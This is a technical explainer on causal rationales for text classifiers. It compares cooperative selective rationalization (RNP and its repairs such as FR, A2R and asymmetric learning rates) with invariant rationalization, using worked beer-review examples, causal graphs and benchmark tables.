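# Causal rationales for text classifiers compared with cooperative selective rationalization

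## What a rationale is and what would make it causal

A rationale is a part of a text, often a phrase or sentence, that a classifier uses as the whole basis for its prediction and that people can read as the explanation. For example, a classifier might pick out the remark about the walk to the station in a long hotel review and use only that remark to predict whether the guest liked the location. Researchers call this approach selective rationalization. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced it and required a rationale to be short. The rationale must also be sufficient, which means that the chosen words alone must lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text.

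Selective rationalization uses two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and outputs a mask with a one for each token it keeps and a zero for each token it drops. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.) The predictor classifies the text using only the kept tokens. For a text $X = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$ and a mask $M = (m_1, \dots, m_l)$, the rationale is $Z = M \odot X = (m_1x_1, \dots, m_lx_l)$, so the predictor receives a zero in place of each dropped token. Many papers call the selector a generator, an extractor or an explainer.

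In the usual set-up, cooperative training, the selector and the predictor learn together to make accurate predictions. Because the selector isn't told which words are right, it can settle on any words that help prediction, including words that merely tend to appear alongside the real reason. Since 2020, researchers have proposed a series of methods for finding the words that cause the label. Whether those methods produce better explanations than cooperative training done well is partly an experimental question, but it also depends on what "cause" means, and researchers in this field don't all use the word in the same way.

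### One beer review

Most experiments use beer reviews. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. The review covers a beer's appearance, aroma and palate (how it feels in the mouth), but the classifier has to predict only the aroma label, which is positive. Human annotators highlighted the remark about aroma, in which the drinker could make out only "a malty cherry whiff" in the smoky bar. The cooperative selector chose only the remark about palate, that the beer "felt very smooth and went down very easily", and the predictor still got the label right.

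It got the label right because beers that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a similar review in *Invariant Rationalization* and point out that smell and palate are related senses, so comments on one correlate with the score for the other. Someone who knew only that the beer felt smooth could reasonably predict a good aroma score, but the smoothness doesn't explain why the aroma scored well.

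In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) divide the content of a text into causal features, spurious features and noise. Causal features directly determine the label; in this review they are the words about aroma. Spurious features, like the praise of the palate, are statistically associated with the label but do not cause it. Noise $N$, which presumably includes the name of the city, carries no information about the label $Y$, so $P(Y \mid N) = P(Y)$. Accuracy is good for distinguishing noise from the other two but much less useful for distinguishing spurious features from causal ones.

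### A graph of how the label arises

To say what "determine" means, these papers draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that a change in A can directly change B. For the beer review the graph fits on one line:

palate text ← beer quality → aroma text → aroma label

Reviewers give a better beer more praise for both its palate and its aroma, and their comments on aroma determine the aroma label. The palate text has no causal effect on this label, but the two are associated because beer quality affects both. Beer quality is therefore a confounder, or common cause, and it is hard to control for because the dataset doesn't record it.

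Liu and colleagues (2023) put numbers on a graph of this shape, with taste in place of palate. Every variable is either good or bad, half of all beers are good, and each arrow passes the value on correctly with probability 0.9. If a review praises the palate, the beer is good with probability 0.9, the review praises the aroma with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the aroma label is positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. Praise for the aroma itself predicts a positive label with probability 0.9, and a guess made without reading the review is right half the time. The palate text is therefore a weaker clue than the aroma text, but strong enough for training to get stuck on.

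An intervention sets a variable directly, which removes the arrows leading into that variable and leaves the other arrows in place. Suppose an editor inserts praise for the palate into every review, whatever the beer was like. The palate text no longer depends on the quality of the beer, and the probability of a positive aroma label stays at 0.5. If the editor inserts praise for the aroma instead, the probability rises to 0.9. The palate text is spurious because finding palate praise in a review raises the estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.756, but inserting it has no effect on the label.

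The graph also shows, through a rule called d-separation, which parts of the text become uninformative once a reader knows other parts. A known variable blocks any path where it is the middle of a chain (→ B →) or a fork (← B →). A collider, where two arrows meet (→ B ←), blocks the path unless B or something downstream of B is known. For example, an overall rating that depends on both smell and feel is a collider. Among beers with a middling overall rating, a fine smell suggests a poor feel, even if the two are unrelated among beers in general. When the known variables block every path between two others, those two variables are d-separated, which means they are statistically independent given what is known.

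In the beer graph, the only path from the palate text to the label runs through the aroma text. Once a reader knows the aroma text, the palate text adds no information about the label. After praise for the aroma, for example, a positive label has probability 0.9 whether or not the drinker liked the palate. But the aroma text still matters to a reader who knows the palate text, because it has a direct arrow to the label. The probability of a positive label is still 0.9 or 0.1, depending on what the drinker wrote about the aroma. In symbols, $Y \perp X_{\text{palate}} \mid X_{\text{aroma}}$, but not $Y \perp X_{\text{aroma}} \mid X_{\text{palate}}$.

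This conflicts with a requirement that many papers place on rationales. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists comprehensiveness alongside sufficiency and compactness. A rationale is comprehensive if nobody can infer the correct label from the words left out. The aroma sentence alone fails this test, because the omitted palate sentence still indicates the label with probability 0.756. A fully comprehensive rationale would have to include the spurious text.

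All of this holds inside the graph, and the graph is an assumption about where the labels came from. In the account that Liu and colleagues gave in 2023, annotators read the comments on aroma and assign the aroma label from them, and the label has no causal effect on the text. That is a fair description of many datasets, but it is not how the beer labels arose. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, took both the text and the ratings from the same drinkers on the website BeerAdvocate. A drinker smells the beer, writes a sentence about it and gives a score. On that account the smell is a common cause of the aroma text and the aroma label, and rewriting the sentence afterwards would not change the score. Nor would the aroma text fully d-separate the palate text from the label, because a path through the beer's quality and its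 actual smell stays open to the extent that the sentence leaves something out. (The drinker in the smoky bar left out a good deal.)

Chang and colleagues draw yet another graph, in which the smell score influences the overall verdict in the review. This arrow from label to text violates the 2023 paper's assumption. The simple graph still works if the label is defined as the one a careful reader of the review would assign. A causal rationale is then the words that reader would rely on. This is a reasonable target, though more modest than the term "causal rationale" suggests.

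### Three things "causal" can mean

One possible claim is that the words cause the label in the data, according to the graph that the researchers assume. Chang and colleagues have this in mind when they object that a rationale can faithfully reflect a model's behaviour and still fail to explain the relationship between inputs and outputs. Explaining that relationship is usually called data-centric explanation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as explaining the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of a specific model. Most of the methods that compete with cooperative training have this aim.

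A claim about the model, that the words cause this particular classifier's output, is easier to test because anyone with access to the classifier can edit a text and run it again. *UNMASK* (2026) removes a suspect feature and compares the predicted probabilities before and after. It counts the feature as "causally exploited" if the probability of the associated label falls by more than a set margin and the fall is statistically significant. *CausaLM* (2020) similarly studies what a given network would have predicted had conditions been different. Features that pass such a test can still be spurious in the data, and the *UNMASK* test is designed to catch those features. For example, the palate remark in the Portland review caused the output, since the predictor received nothing else, but it did not cause the label.

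People easily mistake the claim about the model for the claim about the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes published applied papers that treat a feature's importance score as a fact about the underlying phenomenon, and argues that no standard scoring method supports this without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) repeats the old example of ice cream sales and drownings. Increasing the ice cream sales entered into a model fitted to the data increases the drownings it predicts, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

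Which claim matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts applicants, who want to know why a model reached its decision on their case, with scientists, who fit a model to biological data to discover real relationships. The scientists may need a different calculation. When a model was sparse, meaning that it relied on few features, an importance score that spreads credit across correlated features recovered more of the true features.

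The remaining claim is that the words predict the label equally well when conditions change, which is called stability. Chang and colleagues adopted it as an approximation to the claim about the data, because causality is hard to assess directly. They divide the data into environments, portions in which the mix of inputs differs while the causal link to the label stays the same. In the toy graph, the environments could be beer brands. If one brand's beers are good 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, the probability of a positive label given praise for the aroma stays at 0.9, but given praise for the palate it rises from 0.756 to 0.803, which shows that the palate text is spurious. The test can detect spurious text only if the environments differ in a way that changes how well that text predicts the label. If every brand had the same share of good beers and differed only in, say, the colour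 of the bottle, the palate text would predict equally well everywhere and would pass.

### Faithful, plausible and self-explaining

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider the reason, and so how convincing they find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate, and illustrate why with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the correct answers more and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats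 usefulness to the user as a third quality.

Sun notes that most tools that highlight words work post hoc. They estimate which words mattered to a finished classifier, for example by deleting words one at a time and recording the change in output, and the estimate can be wrong. A system with a selector and a predictor is self-explaining, because the selector first chooses the rationale and the predictor then uses only that rationale, so it cannot use a word that the selector dropped. In 2023, Liu and colleagues concluded that this guarantee makes the rationale faithful, and that the remaining work is to make it plausible.

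Jacovi and Goldberg regard inherent interpretability as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their caution is justified here because the selector has read the entire text, and its choice of words can signal something about the words it left out. Plausibility is also a doubtful goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) presents its pursuit as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation convinces people even when the model is wrong.

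The palate remark is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor used it and nothing else, but it is implausible as a reason for an aroma score. In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues ask whether a rationale that is faithful to the model is also faithful to the dataset. The palate remark is faithful to the model but not to the dataset.

### The review datasets and the usual score

Most of the evidence comes from reviews on BeerAdvocate. McAuley and colleagues collected 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers from the site, with ratings for feel (palate), look (appearance), smell (aroma), taste and overall impression. The average correlation between pairs of ratings is 0.64. To learn which sentences discuss which aspect, they first tried anonymous crowd workers, whose labels matched their own in only about 30 per cent of cases. They then hired two people who could answer questions about beer.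 Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Later papers use these sentence labels as the human highlights.

The beer data come in an original and a decorrelated version, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Lei and colleagues expected the strong correlations between ratings to confuse their model, so they built a decorrelated subset for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression that predicts one rating from the other four, then selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors until the correlation within the subset began to rise. This left about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 per cent. In the decorrelated data, praise for a beer's palate is much less useful for predicting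 the aroma label. Chang and colleagues deliberately returned to the original data because testing whether a method avoids spurious text requires data that contain it.

HotelReview has separate labels for location, service and cleanliness. Its role is less clear. Liu and colleagues described it in 2023 as having less correlation between features, yet a year later Liu and colleagues included it in a set of tests for which, they wrote, the data should contain spurious correlations. The 2023 paper gives these sizes:

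| Dataset | Training reviews (positive / negative) | Reviews with human highlights (positive / negative) | Share of text highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, correlated | 202,385 / 12,897 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer appearance, decorrelated | 16,891 / 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer aroma, correlated | 172,299 / 30,564 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer aroma, decorrelated | 15,169 / 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
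| Beer palate, correlated | 176,038 / 27,639 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Beer palate, decorrelated | 13,652 / 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel location | 7,236 / 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel service | 50,742 / 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 75,049 / 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

Nearly all the beer reviews with highlights are positive (848 out of 877 for aroma), so the beer scores provide very little evidence about rationales for negative reviews. The hotel sets are balanced but small.

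Papers usually report two figures for rationales, sparsity and rationale F1. Sparsity is the share of tokens that the selector keeps. Rationale F1 measures agreement with the human highlights. Some authors also read it as a measure of causality, which assumes that the annotators highlighted the causes. For example, if the annotators highlight 16 tokens in a 100-token review and the selector keeps 10, including 8 of the highlighted ones, sparsity is 10 per cent. Precision, the share of kept tokens that the annotators highlighted, is 8/10 = 0.8. Recall, the share of highlighted tokens that the selector kept, is 8/16 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. If the selector instead kept 10 tokens about the palate, none of them highlighted, F1 would be zero, however accurate the predictor.

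Even a perfect selector could reach a recall of only 0.625 and an F1 of about 0.77 in this example, because it can select only 10 tokens to cover 16. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only at similar sparsity, and many papers report results at about 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

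## How a selector and a predictor learn together

Most methods in this field build on or compete with the one Lei and colleagues published in 2016. Later papers call it RNP, short for the title *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. It trains on texts and labels, without human highlights.

### One training step in RNP

For a single review, a training step runs as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole review, forwards and backwards, and calculates for each token $x_t$ a probability $p_t$ of keeping it.
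2. A random draw turns the probabilities into a mask. Each $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other tokens.
3. The mask blanks out the dropped tokens, which leaves the rationale $Z = M \odot X$.
4. The predictor reads $Z$ and outputs a prediction.
5. A loss function measures the error and adds a penalty for a long or scattered mask.
6. The training procedure adjusts the parameters of both networks slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss.

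Lei and colleagues predicted ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and used squared error as the loss. Most later papers sort the ratings into positive and negative and use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the correct label. Lei and colleagues also tried a selector whose decision on each token depended on its earlier decisions. It was only slightly more precise, and later papers usually keep the independent draws.

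The penalty has one term for length and one for continuity:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1 \sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_{t=2}^{l} |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are set by hand. The second sum counts how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping. In a ten-token review, the masks 0001110000 and 0101010000 both keep three tokens, but the first switches twice and the second six times, so the unbroken phrase gets a smaller penalty. Many later papers, including that of Chang and colleagues, replace the length term with $\lambda_1 \left| \frac{1}{l}\sum_t m_t - \alpha \right|$, where $\alpha$ is a target sparsity. This version penalises rationales that are too short as well as those that are too long.

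The random draw in step 2 makes the selector hard to train. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which traces how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. But a small change in $p_t$ usually leaves the drawn mask exactly as it was, so there is nothing to trace. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but a text of $l$ tokens has $2^l$ masks. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the average from a few draws. Since $\partial p = p \cdot \partial \log p$,

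$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(M)] = \sum_M \text{cost}(M)\,\frac{\partial p(M \mid X)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(M)\,\frac{\partial \log p(M \mid X)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. The last expression is an average over masks that the selector draws, so a handful of draws gives an estimate that is right on average.

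The gradient estimate from a single draw can have the wrong sign. Suppose the selector keeps a certain token with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the token and 0.8 without it. Let $m$ be 1 if the token is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the score behind that probability is $m - 0.5$, and the gradient estimate is the loss times this derivative. A draw that keeps the token gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a draw that drops it gives 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The average is −0.15, so gradient descent correctly raises the score on average, but a draw that keeps the token lowers it.

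*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) instead used the Gumbel-softmax trick to make training faster and more stable, and the trick has become the usual choice. It moves the randomness out of the selector by adding random numbers from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to $\log p_t$ and $\log(1 - p_t)$ for each token. Keeping the token whenever the first total is larger would select it with probability exactly $p_t$. To replace this yes-or-no comparison with a smooth one, the program divides the difference between the totals by a small number called the temperature, then squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $p_t$ is 0.2 and the random number added to the first total is 2.0 larger than the other, the difference between the totals is about 0.61. The mask value is then 0.65 at a temperature of 1 and 0.998 at a temperature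 of 0.1. The second value is almost 1 but still varies smoothly with $p_t$, so backpropagation works.

### From cross-entropy to mutual information

The usual justification for RNP is the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI. The mutual information between the label and the rationale is the amount by which knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

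Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when positive and negative labels are equally common. The dataset fixes $H(Y)$, so the most informative rationale is the one with the smallest $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the rationale.

Nobody can calculate $H(Y \mid Z)$ directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities $P(Y \mid Z)$. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, spell out how cross-entropy takes its place. If $\hat{P}$ is the probability that the predictor outputs, then

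$$-\mathbb{E}[\log \hat{P}(Y \mid Z)] = -\mathbb{E}[\log P(Y \mid Z)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid Z)}{\hat{P}(Y \mid Z)}\right] = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{KL}$$

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the cross-entropy is at least $H(Y \mid Z)$ and equals it when the predictor is perfect. If the predictor fits every candidate rationale perfectly, minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising $I(Y;Z)$.

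In practice, the predictor doesn't fit every possible selection. In the toy beer graph, the aroma text matches the label with probability 0.9, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the palate text matches it with probability 0.756, leaving 0.80 bits. With a perfect predictor, the selector would choose the aroma text because its cross-entropy is lower. But suppose the predictor has trained only on palate text and outputs 0.5 for any remark about aroma. Its cross-entropy is then 1 bit on aroma text and 0.80 bits on palate text, so training favors continuing to select the less informative palate text.

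### What unselected words cannot do

RNP's main attraction is its guarantee that dropped words cannot reach the predictor. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Attention weights, an older kind of explanation, give no such guarantee. An attention-based classifier gives some words more weight than others but reads them all, so a word with a low weight can still have a large effect on the prediction.

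The guarantee holds only if the mask values for excluded words are exactly zero. A Gumbel-softmax mask value of 0.02 passes a scaled-down copy of the word to the predictor, so a program has to round the values before relying on the guarantee. Even a rounded mask hides only the words themselves, and the predictor can still see which positions the selector kept.

### Three clues that predict equally well

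Even perfect training under MMI may not find the causal words. Chang and colleagues show this with an example of a beer review with three parts, each either good (1) or bad (0). The remark about smell, $X_1$, influences the smell label $Y$. The label influences the overall verdict, $X_2$. The remark about palate, $X_3$, depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ and has no direct link to the label.

- $X_1$ is good in half of all reviews, and $Y$ matches $X_1$ with probability 0.9.
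- $X_2$ matches $Y$ with probability 0.9.
- $X_3$ equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ when they agree. When they disagree, it is good or bad with probability 0.5 each.

All three parts predict the label equally well. This is clear for $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the label is positive, they are both good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in which case $X_3$ is good too. They disagree with probability 0.18, and $X_3$ is good in half of those cases, so it is good with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9 overall. Good and bad are equally common for every variable, so the label is also positive with probability 0.9 when $X_3$ is good.

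Each part therefore has the same mutual information with the label, 0.53 bits, and MMI has no reason to prefer $X_1$. In the earlier toy graph the palate text was the weaker clue, so a perfect learner would have passed it over. Here a perfect learner might as well choose at random. (Chang and colleagues break the tie by adding a second environment with a different share of good smells.)

A longer rationale makes the problem worse. If the rationale can include two parts, MMI selects $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. When both are good, the label is positive with probability 0.405/0.41, or about 0.99, and the pair has 0.74 bits of mutual information with the label. The overall verdict doesn't cause the smell label but provides further evidence about it, so MMI selects the pair over the causal remark alone.

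### A private code for the label

In degeneration, the selector and the predictor learn to use a meaningless token pattern as a code for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) describes the simplest case. The selector infers the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word if the label is negative and only the last word if it is positive. The predictor only has to check which end of the text the word came from. The rationale is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

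The guarantee holds in this case because no excluded word reaches the predictor, but the selector has already classified the text and passed on the answer. MMI does not rule out the code either, because the selector's decision to keep a word can carry a lot of information about the label even if the word itself carries none in the dataset.

Codes between the selector and predictor can start by accident. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a negative review of a beer's aroma in which the human highlight includes "stale cereal grains dominate". RNP selected only a hyphen but still predicted the label correctly. The paper explains that a barely trained selector may happen to keep hyphens more often in negative reviews. The predictor learns to use this difference, and its success then rewards the selector for keeping more hyphens. Liu and colleagues later traced the statistical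 origin of such codes to the selector's sampling.

Liu and colleagues also produced degeneration on purpose in the FR paper. Before joint training on the palate label, they trained the selector to keep a review's first token if the label was positive and drop it if the label was negative. They stopped when the selector's choice matched the label about 75 per cent of the time. After joint training, RNP predicted the label with 87.6 per cent accuracy, but its rationale F1 was only 8.8 per cent.

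A better selector can make the problem worse. In 2019, Yu and colleagues built one that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to help choose the rationale. They warned that, in purely cooperative training, this selector only needs to encode its prediction in the rationale, for instance by selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. For a review that called a beer "really cloudy" and compared it to swamp water, the cooperative version selected a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

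### Locked into an early choice

Training can also get stuck on words that carry information but are not the best available. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking and illustrate it with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The selector and the predictor share the payoffs below, and higher is better.

| | Predictor fits the better sentence | Predictor fits the worse sentence |
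|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the better sentence | −1 | −10 |
| Selector keeps the worse sentence | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1. If a poor start leaves both networks on the worse sentence, the payoff is −2. It falls to −10 if only the selector changes and to −20 if only the predictor changes, so both must change together to improve it. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, at −1 and −2, where neither network can improve the payoff by changing alone.

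Yu and colleagues also prove that the training loss is concave in the selector's probabilities, assuming that the predictor always adapts fully to the selector. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average over the possible selections, so it changes linearly with the probabilities. If the predictor is the best one at every point, the loss follows the lower edge of many such lines, which can bend only downwards. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always keeps the same sentence, and training can get stuck at one end even if the loss is lower at the other. The theorem shows only that such traps are possible, because a straight line is also concave, and a predictor able to fit both sentences equally well would leave no trap.

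Researchers tested for traps by planting a comma or a full stop at the start of each beer review so that it matched the aroma label 80 per cent of the time. The real remarks about aroma were better clues, so MMI should have favoured them, but RNP selected the first sentence, which contained the planted mark, in 99.9 per cent of the test reviews. The problem was milder in ordinary training. For the first seven epochs (passes through the training data), RNP selected the overall verdict in more than 20 per cent of reviews when the label was aroma or palate.

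Liu and colleagues found that after about 100 epochs on beer appearance, the tokens RNP selected changed by only about 4 per cent from one update to the next, or roughly two tokens in a 256-token review. Accuracy on the training data kept rising, but accuracy on new reviews and agreement with human highlights did not. When they gave the human highlights to RNP's trained predictors on three hotel tasks, the predictors were sometimes much less accurate than with the selector's own choices. They conclude that the predictor fits the most informative words poorly because it has rarely seen them. That is plausible, but it assumes that the highlights are the most informative words. A selector that signals the label through its choices would also produce this gap.

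### Stronger forms of cooperative training

Degeneration and interlocking can both occur without spurious text in the data. A causal method may therefore outperform plain RNP only because it trains more reliably. A fair comparison needs one of the several proposed versions of cooperative training that avoid these failures.

**Complement control.** In their 2019 paper, Yu and colleagues add a second predictor, trained to predict the label from the unselected words (the complement). They also add the term $\max(\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h, 0)$ to the selector's loss, where $\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ are the losses of the ordinary and complement predictors and $h$ is a margin. The term is zero only when $\mathcal{L}_c$ exceeds $\mathcal{L}_p$ by at least $h$. Later papers call the method 3PLAYER. It works against the first-word, last-word code because such a code leaves all the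 real evidence in the complement, where the second predictor can use it.

But complement control also penalizes correct causal selections. If the selector keeps only $X_1$ in the three-variable example, the complement predictor can use $X_2$ and $X_3$, which together predict the label at least as well as $X_1$ does. The selector can reduce the penalty by adding the overall verdict to the rationale. The training loss therefore contains the same conflict between comprehensiveness and causality.

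Yu and colleagues designed A2R, short for "attention to rationale", in 2021 to prevent interlocking. Its selector gives every token an attention weight. One predictor reads the whole text through these weights, while another reads only the tokens with the highest weights. The selector learns from the first predictor's loss and from a term that measures how far the two predictors' outputs differ. Because the first predictor receives every token with a nonzero weight, it can learn to use a good sentence before the selector gives it high weights. Only the second predictor is used after training, which restores the guarantee about excluded words.

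The FR paper's method, folded rationalization, gives the selector and the predictor the same encoder, the part of a network that turns tokens into numerical representations. Each keeps its own final layer. In plain RNP the predictor's encoder receives only the tokens the selector keeps, but the shared encoder also processes full reviews, in which hyphens are common whatever the label. Liu and colleagues call a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of the label unchanged. They prove that a perfectly trained FR predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative tokens, so it cannot use them as a code for the label. They acknowledge that the proof mainly concerns idealised models that fit the data perfectly. In the test with the pre-trained selector, FR's rationale F1 was 51.0 per cent, compared with 8.8 for RNP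 and 67.0 for FR from an ordinary start.

In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) corrupt the selected rationale before the predictor reads it. During training, their method (later called NIR) randomly replaces some of the less important words with other words from the vocabulary. It measures importance by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. Punctuation and words like "the" score low, so the noise repeatedly disrupts any code the selector builds from them. The method also draws replacements mainly from low-scoring words, to avoid inserting a strong clue to the label. They combined this with an adapted A2R and used BERT, a large pre-trained language model, as the selector. They argue that powerful selectors are especially good at exploiting a predictor's quirks.

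Liu and colleagues object that if an inserted word helps the predictor, the selector gets the credit for the word it replaced. They instead swap some of the selected tokens, usually 30 per cent, for unselected tokens from the same review. This teaches the predictor about words near the current choice. They first trained the predictor on completely random selections, but it learned nothing useful because about 82 per cent of the tokens in a beer review have nothing to do with appearance.

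The simplest repair keeps RNP's structure but gives the predictor a lower learning rate than the selector. A learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. In the FR paper, RNP's rationales were best when the predictor's rate was about one-fifth of the selector's. In *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set the predictor's rate to the selector's rate multiplied by the share of tokens the selector keeps. If the selector keeps 15 per cent of a review, the predictor learns at 15 per cent of the selector's rate.

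They explain the benefit with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a predictor's output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. Take a rationale $Z_0$ from a negative review and a rationale $Z_1$ from a positive one, a distance $d$ apart in meaning. If the predictor's outputs miss the correct values of 0 and 1 by $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$, then

$$1 - \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1 \le L \cdot d(Z_0, Z_1)$$

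For example, if $L$ is 5 and the rationales are 0.1 apart, the two errors must add up to at least 0.5. To reduce them, either the predictor can become steeper, which lets it tell nearly identical scraps of text apart, or the selector can find rationales that differ more in meaning. When the predictor learns slowly, reducing the errors depends more on the selector. In hotel reviews, human highlights from positive and negative reviews were further apart on average than randomly selected text. The share-of-tokens rule is a heuristic, but on beer reviews every tested ratio below one gave much better rationales than equal rates.

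A deliberately bad start shows how much these repairs can matter. Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each review, which usually describes appearance, and then trained both networks on the palate label. Later papers repeated the test and obtained these values of rationale F1, in per cent:

| Epochs on the opening sentence | RNP | A2R | FR | Unequal learning rates |
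|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 68.2 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for RNP and A2R come from the 2021 paper, where the selectors chose whole sentences rather than individual tokens. A2R's collapse after 20 epochs is hard to attribute to interlocking, because Yu and colleagues repeated the run with the link between the two predictors switched off, which in theory removes interlocking, and it failed in the same way.

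Slowing the predictor also helped with BERT, raising rationale F1 on beer appearance from 14.7 per cent with plain RNP to 85.0 per cent. However, these experiments, like those with FR, used the decorrelated beer reviews. The Lipschitz argument gives no reason to expect a selector to avoid spurious text that strongly predicts the label. Praise and criticism of a beer's palate differ in meaning about as much as praise and criticism of its aroma, so a smooth predictor can use either.

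## Rationales that predict equally well in every environment

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the three clues in the three-variable example, so Chang and colleagues also use the environment each review comes from. Their method, invariant rationalization (INVRAT), searches for a rationale whose relationship with the label stays the same in every environment.

Suppose that the reviews so far concern one brewery and that a second brewery makes better-smelling beer. The share of good smell remarks, $P(X_1=1)$, rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The other probabilities in the example stay the same, but the three clues now differ:

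| Clue | Positive label if the clue is good, first brewery | Positive label if the clue is good, second brewery | Negative label if the clue is bad, second brewery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell remark, $X_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overall verdict, $X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| Palate remark, $X_3$ | 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.883 |

The figures for the verdict change because positive labels are more common at the second brewery, where they make up 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of reviews. A good verdict accompanies a positive label in 0.58 × 0.9 = 52.2 per cent of reviews and a negative label in 0.42 × 0.1 = 4.2 per cent, so the probability of a positive label given a good verdict is 52.2/56.4, or about 0.926. The figures for the smell remark stay the same because the label arises from it in the same way at both breweries, however common good smells are.

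Pooling the two sets of reviews would make matters worse for cooperative training. In an equal mixture, the verdict leaves 0.467 bits of uncertainty about the label and the smell remark leaves 0.469. The two scored equally under MMI when there was one brewery, but with two the verdict scores slightly better. The second environment helps only if the training procedure uses information about which environment each review came from.

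### The constraint and the game

INVRAT keeps the MMI objective and adds a constraint. If $E$ is the environment, the selector should solve

$$\max_{M} I(Y;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = M \odot X, \quad Y \perp E \mid Z$$

with the usual limits on length and continuity. The last condition means that once a reader knows the rationale, learning which brewery made the beer adds no information about the label.

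The idea comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors proposed in 2019. IRM looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Lopez-Paz, one of the co-authors, notes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that for cross-entropy and an unrestricted classifier, this amounts to the same independence condition. INVRAT's representation is a piece of the text, so people can read it.

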